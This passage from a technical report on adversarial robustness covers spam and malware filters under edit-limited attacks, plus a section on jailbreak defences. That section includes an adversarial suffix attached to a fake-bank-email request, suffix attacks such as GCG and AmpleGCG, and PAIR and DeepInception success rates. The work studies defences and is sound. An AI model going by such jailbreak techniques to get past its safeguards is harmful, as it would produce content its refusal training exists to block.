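When k is too low, the defender has to suppose that the original contained some of the good words by chance. Each such word divides the weight by 19, because a good word is 19 times as likely to be absent from spam as present. If k is one word too low, any of the three good words could be the one that was there by chance, so the weight falls by a factor of 19/3, or about six. If k is two words too low, the weight falls by a factor of about 120.

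A limit that is one too low is therefore good enough here, but only because good words are fairly common in spam. If each occurred in 0.5% of spam instead of 5%, a defender with k = 2 would calculate a spam probability of 0.49 and deliver the message.

The result also depends on how likely she thinks each number of additions below the limit is. Suppose she thinks the spammer is equally likely to aim for any number from zero to k. The table gives the probability that a message is spam if it started as only the word "free".

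| Good words actually added | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

If she blocks any message whose probability of being spam is above one half, she still catches a spammer who adds one word more than she allowed for, but misses one who adds two more. If she counts a blocked legitimate message as three times as bad as delivered spam, her threshold rises to 0.75. When k = 1, she then delivers the spam message with two added words, which is only one over the limit.

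An attacker can defeat this filter without exceeding any of these limits by using a kind of edit it doesn't account for. Suppose the spammer makes two edits, disguising "free" and adding "meeting". The filter now recognizes only "meeting" and, with k = 3 and evenly spread beliefs, calculates a spam probability of 0.13. Because the defender only considers insertions, she never restores a missing word, so her sum omits the true original, which contains "free", whatever the value of k.

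Naveiro and colleagues didn't test ACRA against spammers who add more words than the defender has allowed for.

### Past the end of a certificate

A certificate for k edits covers only attacks of k edits or fewer. If the attacker makes more, the certificate is still true but doesn't apply to the attack. The classifier may well still give the right answer, but the defender has no proof that it will.

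In the example of erase-and-check, an attacker added "lamp seven whereby" to a request for a fake bank email. With k = 4, the defender erased all three words and recognized the request as harmful. With k = 2, she could have erased only the last two, leaving "Write a fake bank email lamp". The filter labelled that text harmless, so she would have accepted the prompt. A better filter might have recognized the request as harmful with "lamp" still attached. Kumar and colleagues' results with random erasures suggest that filters often recognize harmful requests when some of the added text remains.

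For random deletion, we can calculate how much harder the attacker has to work just past the certified radius. In the earlier example of a 200-word spam message, with a deletion rate of 95% and 99% of the votes for "spam", the certificate covers 13 replaced words. With more replacements, the attacker can win only if the classifier changes its label for enough of the copies that contain a replaced word.

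| Words replaced | Copies that contain a replaced word | Share of those copies that must be labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 49% | he can't win |
| 14 | 51% | 96% |
| 20 | 64% | 76% |
| 40 | 87% | 56% |

These shares assume the arrangement of votes that most favours the attacker. With 14 replacements, the affected copies contain on average one or two replaced words and about eight or nine of the spammer's original words. One or two words probably won't change a spam filter's label 96% of the time, so the real limit of this defence is likely to be well above 13. The attacker's task is much easier with 40 replacements, but the protection doesn't end suddenly at any particular number of edits.

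Monotonic classifiers have no limit on insertions to exceed, so only other kinds of edit can defeat them.

### Malware detectors and unrestricted attackers

The most thorough tests of how these defences perform against attackers who exceed the limit come from malware detection. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained detectors to withstand a small number of edits, then attacked them with programs that had no limit on edits.

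A PDF file is a tree of objects. The detectors used 3,514 binary features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the tree. Chen and colleagues counted edits by branch. A file has up to 42 branches directly under the root, and one edit means inserting anything, or deleting anything, within one of them. This unit gives the attacker a lot of freedom, because a single insertion in the branch that holds the pages can switch on as many as 1,195 features, although a change to the metadata branch affects at most four.

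They trained neural networks with a refined form of interval bounds, adding the worst possible loss within the limit to the ordinary loss. The next table shows the share of about 3,400 malicious test files for which they could prove that no attack of a given size would succeed. The monotonic classifier is a set of 100 small decision trees, and its figures for deletions are lower bounds.

| Edits covered in training | False positive rate | 1 branch deleted | 2 branches deleted | Insertions in 1 branch | Insertions in 41 branches |
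|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 deletion | 0.33% | 100% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 insertion | 0.59% | 46% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 deletion, 1 insertion | 0.56% | 100% | 85% | 92% | 0% |
| 1 deletion, 1 insertion, unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99% | 59% | 99% | 89% |
| Unlimited insertions (monotonic) | 1.78% | 8% | 0% | 99% | 99% |

Training against one deletion also gave most files a guarantee against two. After training against insertions in one branch, no file had a guarantee against insertions in 41 branches, though that is a much bigger jump than from one deletion to two. The insertion training also made the detector less robust to deletions, and the share of files with a guarantee against one deletion fell from 90% to 46%. Training a detector against one kind of edit may therefore leave it more vulnerable to another kind than if it had not been trained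 against edits at all.

A zero in the table means only that a proof is missing, so the network may still withstand some attacks. Chen and colleagues ran an automated attack on two of the networks for which they could prove nothing about insertions in 41 branches. One was trained on simulated attacks, without interval bounds, and still labelled 87.3% of the attacked files correctly. The other was trained with interval bounds for one deletion and one insertion, and labelled none correctly.

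The first network's measured accuracy of 87.3% against 41 branches is too optimistic. When the same attack could use only one branch, accuracy was lower, at 84.6%. An attacker who may use 41 branches can choose to use one, so the true accuracy for 41 branches can't be above 84.6%. The measured figure was higher because the attack searched badly. A defender who relies on tests beyond the limit her certificate covers has this problem in general, because a test shows only what one attacker managed to find.

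Chen and colleagues then removed the limit and attacked with an improved version of EvadeML, which alters real malicious files. Against four detectors that had no protection against unlimited insertions, it produced undetected versions of all 495 files, taking three days to two weeks per detector.

| Detector | Features changed in the first file to get through | Features changed by the time every file got through |
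|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 49 | 133 |
| Trained on simulated attacks | 39 | 252 |
| Vote over versions with a branch deleted | 134 | 300 |
| Trained with interval bounds for 1 deletion and 1 insertion | 159 | 475 |

The limited defence therefore didn't stop an unlimited attacker, but he had to change 3.6 times as many features as he did against the ordinary network. The extra changes may not inconvenience him much, since a program makes them and the file's owner never sees them.

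The program made little progress against the monotonic classifier or the network trained on all three kinds of edit, so Chen and colleagues designed attacks for those two. The monotonic classifier, which had guarantees for 99% of files against any number of insertions, failed on every file after at most ten feature changes. The attack combined deletions with moving the malicious code elsewhere in the file. After three weeks, the network trained on all three kinds of edit still detected 44% of the files, and the search had stopped making progress. Chen and colleagues say the attack would need improvement to evade the network fully.

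Another attacker inserted malicious content into a harmless file. The defender's limits apply to changes to a malicious file, so none of them covers this attack. The network trained on one deletion and one insertion detected none of the 250 resulting files. The monotonic classifier detected 48.8%, and the network trained on all three kinds detected 50.8%. An equivalent email would be a genuine newsletter with one line of sales pitch in the middle, which may be hundreds of edits away from any spam message in the training data.

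Some of the attacks in these experiments are less dangerous than they appear. One attack changed the features directly and evaded the ordinary network on every file with at most 19 changes. But when Chen and colleagues turned the altered features back into real PDF files, an average of about 94% of attempts failed across the detectors, mostly because the changes had broken the malicious code.

### Tests on text

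Tests of text classifiers often allow the attacker no more edits than the defender assumes. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), for example, evaluates a defence with four automated attacks that replace words. Each attack stops at a preset maximum number of replacements, 20 for one of them. A low success rate in such a test may mean that the classifier is robust, or only that the attacker ran out of edits. The paper also reports the percentage of words replaced, which gives some idea of how difficult the classifier was to fool.

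Other tests keep the number of edits small but change the kind of edit. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained text-message filters on some families of attack and tested them on families left out of training. Protection carried over almost completely to attacks of the same type, but it was much weaker against changes to the text's encoding, such as replacing a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet. Replacing one letter counts as one edit whether the limit is on characters or words, so it fits within almost any limit, but the filter may no longer recognize the word.

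These attacks also work outside the laboratory. Salman and colleagues used only alterations that survive delivery over a real phone network, and every messaging app, commercial service and public model they tested was vulnerable. Their remedy is a group of classifiers that split text into tokens differently, so a change that confuses one may not confuse the others. The group worked best when a minority of its members was enough to flag a message, but that setting also blocks legitimate messages more often.

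An attacker can also exceed what a defender assumed without making more edits, by searching harder for the best ones. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using language models trained to filter spam and perform other classification tasks. Each attack appended a fixed number of tokens, either 10 or 25. The success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computation to choose those tokens, even when the models had been adversarially trained.

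On the spam task, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate while increasing his computation more slowly than the defender increased hers. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might favour the defender. In larger models, protection also often transferred better to a type of attack that wasn't used in training. Longer searches don't weaken a certificate.

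### Training on short suffixes and facing long ones

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is often the last filter between a request and an answer. An attacker may try to get an answer anyway by appending a suffix of meaningless-looking tokens, and longer suffixes tend to work better. Developers can train the model on attacked prompts, but producing long suffixes for training takes a lot of computation. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines how long the training suffixes need to be. In this report's terms, k is the length of the training suffixes and m is the length of the attacker's suffix, which may be much greater.

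They first analysed a very simplified transformer that has one layer, leaves out the usual nonlinear step, and predicts numbers instead of words. Each prompt contains N worked examples followed by a question. An example is a list of d numbers with its correct answer, and all the answers in a prompt follow the same hidden linear rule. The attacker appends m further examples and may shift the numbers in each by a limited amount. The model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and the true answer under the most damaging such attack.

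Fu and colleagues couldn't solve the training problem exactly, so they analysed a model that minimizes an upper bound on the training loss instead. They proved that, after training with k altered examples, its error against m altered examples is at most

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{m^2}{k^4}\right)$$

where O(·) means "at most some constant times". The proof assumes that k and m are at most of the same order as N, and that the attacker can shift each example by an amount of order √d.

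Only the last term depends on the attack, and m²/k⁴ is the fourth power of √m/k. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training suffixes keeps the bound the same. If it becomes 100 times as long, training suffixes ten times as long are enough. This is the basis for the paper's claim that training on suffixes of about √M tokens is enough to defend against an attack of M tokens.

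The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be far lower. It therefore doesn't prove that a model trained on shorter suffixes would fail, or that the error follows √m/k. It also doesn't give a usable number of tokens, because the constants are unspecified.

This bound is also quite loose. Its full version is always at least four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero, which would be immune to every attack but useless. The theorem shows that longer attacks can't raise the error without limit if the training length grows fast enough with the attack length, but it doesn't show that the trained model predicts well.

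Fu and colleagues tested five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). They trained each model on GCG suffixes of length k, with k set to 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. They then attacked the trained models with suffixes of eight lengths m, from 5 to 120 tokens, on 100 harmful requests. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. This gave 48 combinations of k and m for each model and attack.

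If the attack's success depends on √m/k, a model trained on 20 tokens should resist 80-token suffixes about as well as a model trained on 5 tokens resists 5-token suffixes, because the ratio is 0.45 in both cases. Fu and colleagues tested the general pattern by calculating the correlation between the ratio and the attack's success rate. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. These are the results for two of the models.

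| Attack | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, also used in training | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

For GCG, the correlation was above 0.7 in all five models. For the other four attacks, which also append suffixes, it held in only some models. Low correlations don't always mean poor protection. Training reduced the success of AmpleGCG and Zhu's AutoDAN to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation for the ratio to explain. For BEAST and GCQ, Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not prepare a model well for others. Even where the correlation was missing, though, these two attacks succeeded at most half the time.

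The correlation doesn't show that the square root belongs in the ratio. Attacks generally succeed more often when the attacker's suffix is longer and less often when the training suffixes are longer, so any ratio that rises with m and falls with k would tend to correlate with success, including plain m/k.

Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with attacks six times as long. This result doesn't depend on the exact formula. Training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The trained models answered ordinary requests somewhat worse than before, but still about as well as an older reference model or better.

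Suffixes much longer than those used in training did not defeat these models. Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use suffixes: PAIR, which rewords the request, and DeepInception, which places it inside a fictional scene. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Model | No training | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 40 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
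| PAIR | Vicuna | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5 | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception | Qwen2.5 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on suffixes helped against both DeepInception and PAIR, even though neither resembles the attacks used in training. Training suffixes of 20 tokens were enough to stop every DeepInception attempt. Against PAIR, the shortest training suffixes produced nearly all of the improvement, and suffixes ten times as long made no clear difference. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna varied between 42% and 55% without a trend, and with only 100 requests, differences of that size could easily be chance. Whatever the value of k, PAIR still succeeded about half the time against Vicuna and about a fifth of the time against Qwen2.5.

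## How many edits attackers need, and how to set the limit

No limit on added words covers a message the attacker has rewritten, but a defender who expects added words still has to choose a value for k. She can start from the number of edits attackers need against classifiers with no special defence. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of filter, with results ranging from one word to more than a hundred.

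### What the attacker knows

Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam delivered. They tested naive Bayes and a maximum entropy filter, which fits its word weights directly to distinguish spam from legitimate mail.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses good words, sends no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
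| Uses the first good words his tests find | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Uses the best good words his tests find | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

To find the best words, the spammer takes a message that the filter barely blocks and adds a good word and a spam word. If the filter delivers the result, the good word outweighs the spam word. Repeating this with different spam words lets him rank the good words by strength.

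The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when not under attack, but it gave a few words very large weights. Adding its strongest good word moves the median blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Even a spammer who knew every weight would therefore have to add at least two words to get that message past the maximum entropy filter, and at least eight to get it past naive Bayes.

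Lowd and Meek set both filters' thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that mail was really spam that users had mislabelled. When they allowed only 5% to be blocked, the filters were easier to evade. A mail provider that wants very few false positives should therefore expect spammers to need fewer words than the table shows.

### From characters to single words

*Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers* (Burago and Lowd, 2015) counts added characters instead of words. The target is a spam filter that records which characters tend to follow which in spam and in legitimate mail, then checks which set of statistics better predicts a new message. The spammer has a sample of mail similar to the filter's training data and can see the filter's verdicts. He appends generated text until the filter delivers his message.

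The median spam message had to grow by 70% when the generated text only imitated legitimate mail, but by 8% when the spammer tuned the text to the filter. The mean growth with tuned text was 11%, according to the paper's table of results, though its summary gives that figure as the median. For a 2,000-character email, 8% is 160 characters, or "meeting" appended twenty times. One in twenty messages had to grow by about a third or more.

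Classifiers with few features can fail after far fewer edits. Gallego and colleagues tested a linear classifier that uses 76 binary features to sort programs into harmless software and three kinds of malware. Their attacker worked as in ACRA's experiments, knowing the classifier's probabilities.

| Features the attacker may change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 45% |
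| 4 | 42% |

About half of the files were malware, and the attacker altered only those. The first change therefore caused new errors on roughly a third of all the malware.

Changing one word is often enough to fool a classifier when the text is short. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) examined successful attacks by three existing programs that can change any number of words. Between 17% and 67% of those attacks, depending on the program and the collection of texts, had changed only one word. They then built an attack that never replaces more than one word. Against BERT, a small language model they had trained as a classifier, it succeeded on 83% of news items, 94% of film reviews and 92% of texts in a hate speech collection. These texts averaged between 23 and 43 words.

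The attacker needs access to BERT's internal calculations to find the 50 words most effective at changing its answers. After that, he only has to try them in different positions, so an insider could leak the list to people with no access to the model. Xu and colleagues also used 197 hours of processor time to try every word in the vocabulary at every position in a set of news items. They found that 95% of the words could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the items, although many of the resulting sentences would make no sense.

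*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) compares six neural networks on the Enron emails. The attacker could see spam scores but not how the networks worked inside. He used one of the six, an LSTM (a recurrent network), to pick the most spam-like 3% of the words in the collection, and deleted those words, misspelled them or replaced them with synonyms. In a separate attack, he added one sentence typical of legitimate mail. The table shows the share of 3,247 spam messages that got through.

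| Filter | No attack | Words deleted | Characters inserted in words | Synonyms | One sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1% | 72% | 74% | 7% | 3% |
| Fully connected | 1% | 42% | 43% | 6% | 18% |
| Convolutional | 1% | 46% | 47% | 5% | 3% |
| LSTM with attention | 1% | 40% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformer | 3% | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| DistilBERT | 5% | 38% | 73% | 10% | 16% |

(The convolutional network's figure for the added sentence comes from a test that also altered legitimate mail, because the row for the sentence alone appears to contain a misprint.)

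The attacker used the LSTM's scores to choose which words to delete, and the deletions worked better against the LSTM than against the other five models. A defender who keeps her filter's scores secret therefore probably forces the attacker to make more edits.

A defender can't derive a value of k from these results. A list containing 3% of a collection's words might match one word in one email and thirty in another, and Hotoğlu and colleagues don't report the number of edits per message. The added sentence is easier to count, as one edit if the defender limits blocks of text and perhaps fifteen if she limits words.

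### Why defended filters take more edits

Setting k to one of these measured numbers would be a mistake, because they reflect how weak the filter was rather than how many words a spammer can add. A spammer who stops after 29 words stops because his message has got through, and he could have added a thirtieth. Once the defender strengthens the filter, the spammer needs more words to get through and so has good reason to add them.

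When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, which would raise the nine words of the best attack to between 14 and 18. In the toy filter, a spammer whose message contains only "free" must add two good words to get past plain naive Bayes and three to get past the filter designed for k = 1. Training the PDF detector against a few edits also forced the attacker to change more features.

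Other experiments kept the number of edits fixed and measured how many attacks still worked. Xu and colleagues trained BERT on texts with one word changed, which cut the success rate of their one-word attack from 83% to 34% on news items and from 92% to 64% on the hate speech collection. Accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed. For the malware classifier, Gallego and colleagues' Bayesian defence raised accuracy under one-feature attacks from 52% to 66%, close to the 68% it reached with no attack. They didn't report how the defended classifier performed when two, three or four features were changed, so it is unclear how many more changes an attacker would need.

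The measured number of edits can also be too high if the attack was weak. The spammer who guessed his words needed 112 to pass a filter that a better-informed spammer could pass with 29. To find the fewest edits that work, a defender should use the strongest attack she can run, then assume that a real attacker may make more edits than that.

### When the edits change the right answer

A limit can also be too high, as the bomb shelter question showed for erase-and-check. In email, adding one word turns the phishing message "Send us your bank password" into "Never send us your bank password", which a real bank might write. A classifier certified to block the first message even after one word is inserted must also block the second.

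Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse this problem for any measure of distance. In terms of edits, let k\*(x) be the smallest number of edits that turns a message x into one that truly belongs to another class:

$$k^*(x) = \min \{\, d(x, x') : \text{the true label of } x' \text{ differs from that of } x \,\}$$

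where d is the edit distance and x′ has to be a meaningful text, because gibberish has no true label. If k is at least k\*(x), a classifier that gives x and everything within k edits of it the same label must be wrong about at least one message.

If k is smaller, the classifier isn't forced into this error, but it may still miss attacks that use more than k edits. For the phishing email, k\* is 1, yet a spammer could append twenty good words without making the message any less malicious. The limit must be at least twenty to cover that attack, but any limit of one or more forces the classifier to give a wrong answer.

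Changing the unit from words to characters or tokens can't remove this conflict entirely. Removing it would require a measure of distance that always places messages of the same class closer together than messages of different classes. With such a measure, one could classify any message perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as the original classification problem.

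One demonstration of the problem used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, where changing a pixel is the equivalent of an edit. A program altered 100 images to resemble a different digit while changing as few pixels as possible. For 55 of the altered images, at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit. The median number of pixels changed in those 55 was 25 out of 784.

An ordinary network gave the same answer as people on 80% of the images whose label people had changed. Two networks designed to resist changes to many pixels agreed with people on only 38% and 47% of these images. They had learned to ignore changes that people considered decisive.

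A valid certificate can guarantee that a classifier keeps an image's original label even when the attacker's changes have made that label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% when an attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered within that limit, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

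Short texts reach this point quickly. Human raters judged that only 87% of Xu and colleagues' altered news items and 93% of their film reviews kept their original label. So even with a limit of one word, the classifier may be right to change its answer on some texts. Edits can also make spam ineffective before they make it legitimate. In one of Hotoğlu and colleagues' examples, inserting characters equal to 30% of a word's length turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost", which many readers wouldn't recognise.

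A defender can estimate k\* for her own mail by asking people to turn spam into plausible legitimate messages with as few edits as possible. Tramèr and colleagues mention that Kaushik and colleagues (2019) collected minimal edits of this kind for other language tasks. If people need very few edits, the defender can restrict which edits are allowed instead of lowering k. An attack set that allows inserting "meeting" and "attached" but not "never" can permit many more insertions before it includes honest mail.

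### Choosing a limit from a curve

Gallego and colleagues use what they call security evaluation curves, which plot a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. For an edit limit, the horizontal axis is m, the number of edits the attacker may make. A defender can use such curves to choose k as follows:

1. Decide which edits to count and in what unit.
2. Train or configure one filter for each limit under consideration, including one with no defence.
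3. Attack each filter with at most m edits, raising m well past the largest of those limits, and plot the share of spam it still catches.
4. Measure how much legitimate mail each filter blocks and how long it takes per message.
5. Have people read a sample of the altered messages, to find out when they stop being spam.
6. Choose a filter, and report its whole curve along with the value of k.

The fifth step is necessary because the standard test can't show that a limit is too high. The test counts the original label as correct however much the message has changed, so a classifier that keeps this label even when the meaning changes gets a good score.

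To compare the curves, the defender has to estimate how often spammers make each number of edits. For the toy filter, suppose half of all spammers add no good words, 30% add one, 15% add two and 5% add three. Averaging over these attacks gives the following results.

| Filter | Spam caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes | 69% | 16% |
| Best filter for k = 1 | 74% | 9% |
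| Monotonic filter | 80% | 10% |

The monotonic filter catches 5.9 percentage points more spam than the filter for k = 1 but also blocks 1.25 points more legitimate mail. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the monotonic filter is the best of the three unless the defender considers blocking a legitimate message more than 4.7 times as bad as delivering a spam message. Above that ratio, the filter for k = 1 is better, even though it catches no spam when spammers add three words.

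Computing time can determine the limit, k, before other considerations do, and a limit that is practical for one defence may be too slow for another. For an email with 10 of the filter's 54 words, raising k from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of edits that ACRA has to compare by about 6,000. For the same increase, erase-and-check for suffixes needs only two more runs of its classifier.

Accuracy can fall unevenly as an attacker makes more changes, so a test that stops early can mislead. The malware classifier lost 16 points of accuracy to the first changed feature, two to the second and six to the third. A defender who stopped testing after two changes might have concluded that further changes hardly matter. If accuracy rises as the attacker is allowed more changes, that is a sign of a weak attack, as with the PDF detector that seemed to do better when the attacker could alter more branches.

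Hotoğlu and colleagues found that altering more than 30% of a word's characters had little further effect on accuracy, presumably because the filter had already stopped recognizing the word. A defender who sees accuracy level off this way might count the whole word as one edit instead of setting a limit in characters.

Results beyond k are worth reporting because two filters designed for the same limit can fail very differently once an attacker exceeds it. One might miss a few more messages with each extra word the attacker edits, while the other might miss every message after just one extra word.

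### A probability for each limit

A Bayesian defender doesn't have to commit to one value of k. She can give each limit a probability and average the weights that ACRA assigns to each possible original:

$$P(x \to x') = \sum_{k} P(k)\, P_k(x \to x')$$

Here $P_k(x \to x')$ is the probability that a spammer whose limit is k would turn x into x′. The toy defender used a distribution of this kind when it assumed that half of all spammers leave their messages alone and the other half add two words.

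Take the toy message with "free" and all three good words again. Its weighted sum over possible originals was 0.0058 for k = 1, which gave a spam probability of only 0.32, and 0.8000 for k = 3. If the defender gives k = 1 a probability of 98% and k = 3 a probability of 2%, the sum becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.0058 + 0.02 \times 0.8000 \approx 0.0217$$

The legitimate side is still 0.0125, so the spam probability is 0.0217 / 0.0342, or about 0.63, and she blocks the message. A small doubt has a large effect because "free" alone is so common in spam. She would block the message if she gave k = 3 any probability above about 0.8%. If she considers blocking a legitimate message three times as bad as delivering spam, that threshold rises to about 4%.

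Her false positives increase because she now blocks the 1.25% of legitimate mail that also contains all four words. She also has to sum over a larger origin set. Raising k from 1 to 3 increases the number of possible originals from four to eight for the toy message, and from 11 to 176 for the email with 10 of 54 words.

ACRA could draw a limit for each simulated spammer, as it does his gains and costs. With 1,000 simulations per original, about 20 of the spammers would have a limit of three. That would reduce the work for this email from 3 billion comparisons to about 60 million, but 20 simulated spammers are far too few to estimate which of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 possible edits a real spammer would choose.

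A probability distribution over the edit limit k can't make up for a poor model of what the attacker does within each limit. In their malware experiment, Gallego and colleagues tried a simple defence that correctly assumed the attacker would change one feature, but treated every possible original one change away from the observed sample as equally likely. Its accuracy was 52%, the same as with no defence.

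Spreading belief over several limits takes much less computation during training, because the defender can draw a new limit for each simulated attack and never has to sum over originals. Gallego and colleagues do something similar for images. They draw the number of steps in each simulated attack from a Poisson distribution, which makes numbers near its average most likely but sets no maximum, and they also draw the step size at random. On handwritten digits, the resulting network withstood two kinds of attack better than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. Their method also changed other parts of training, so the varied attack strength may account for only some of the improvement.
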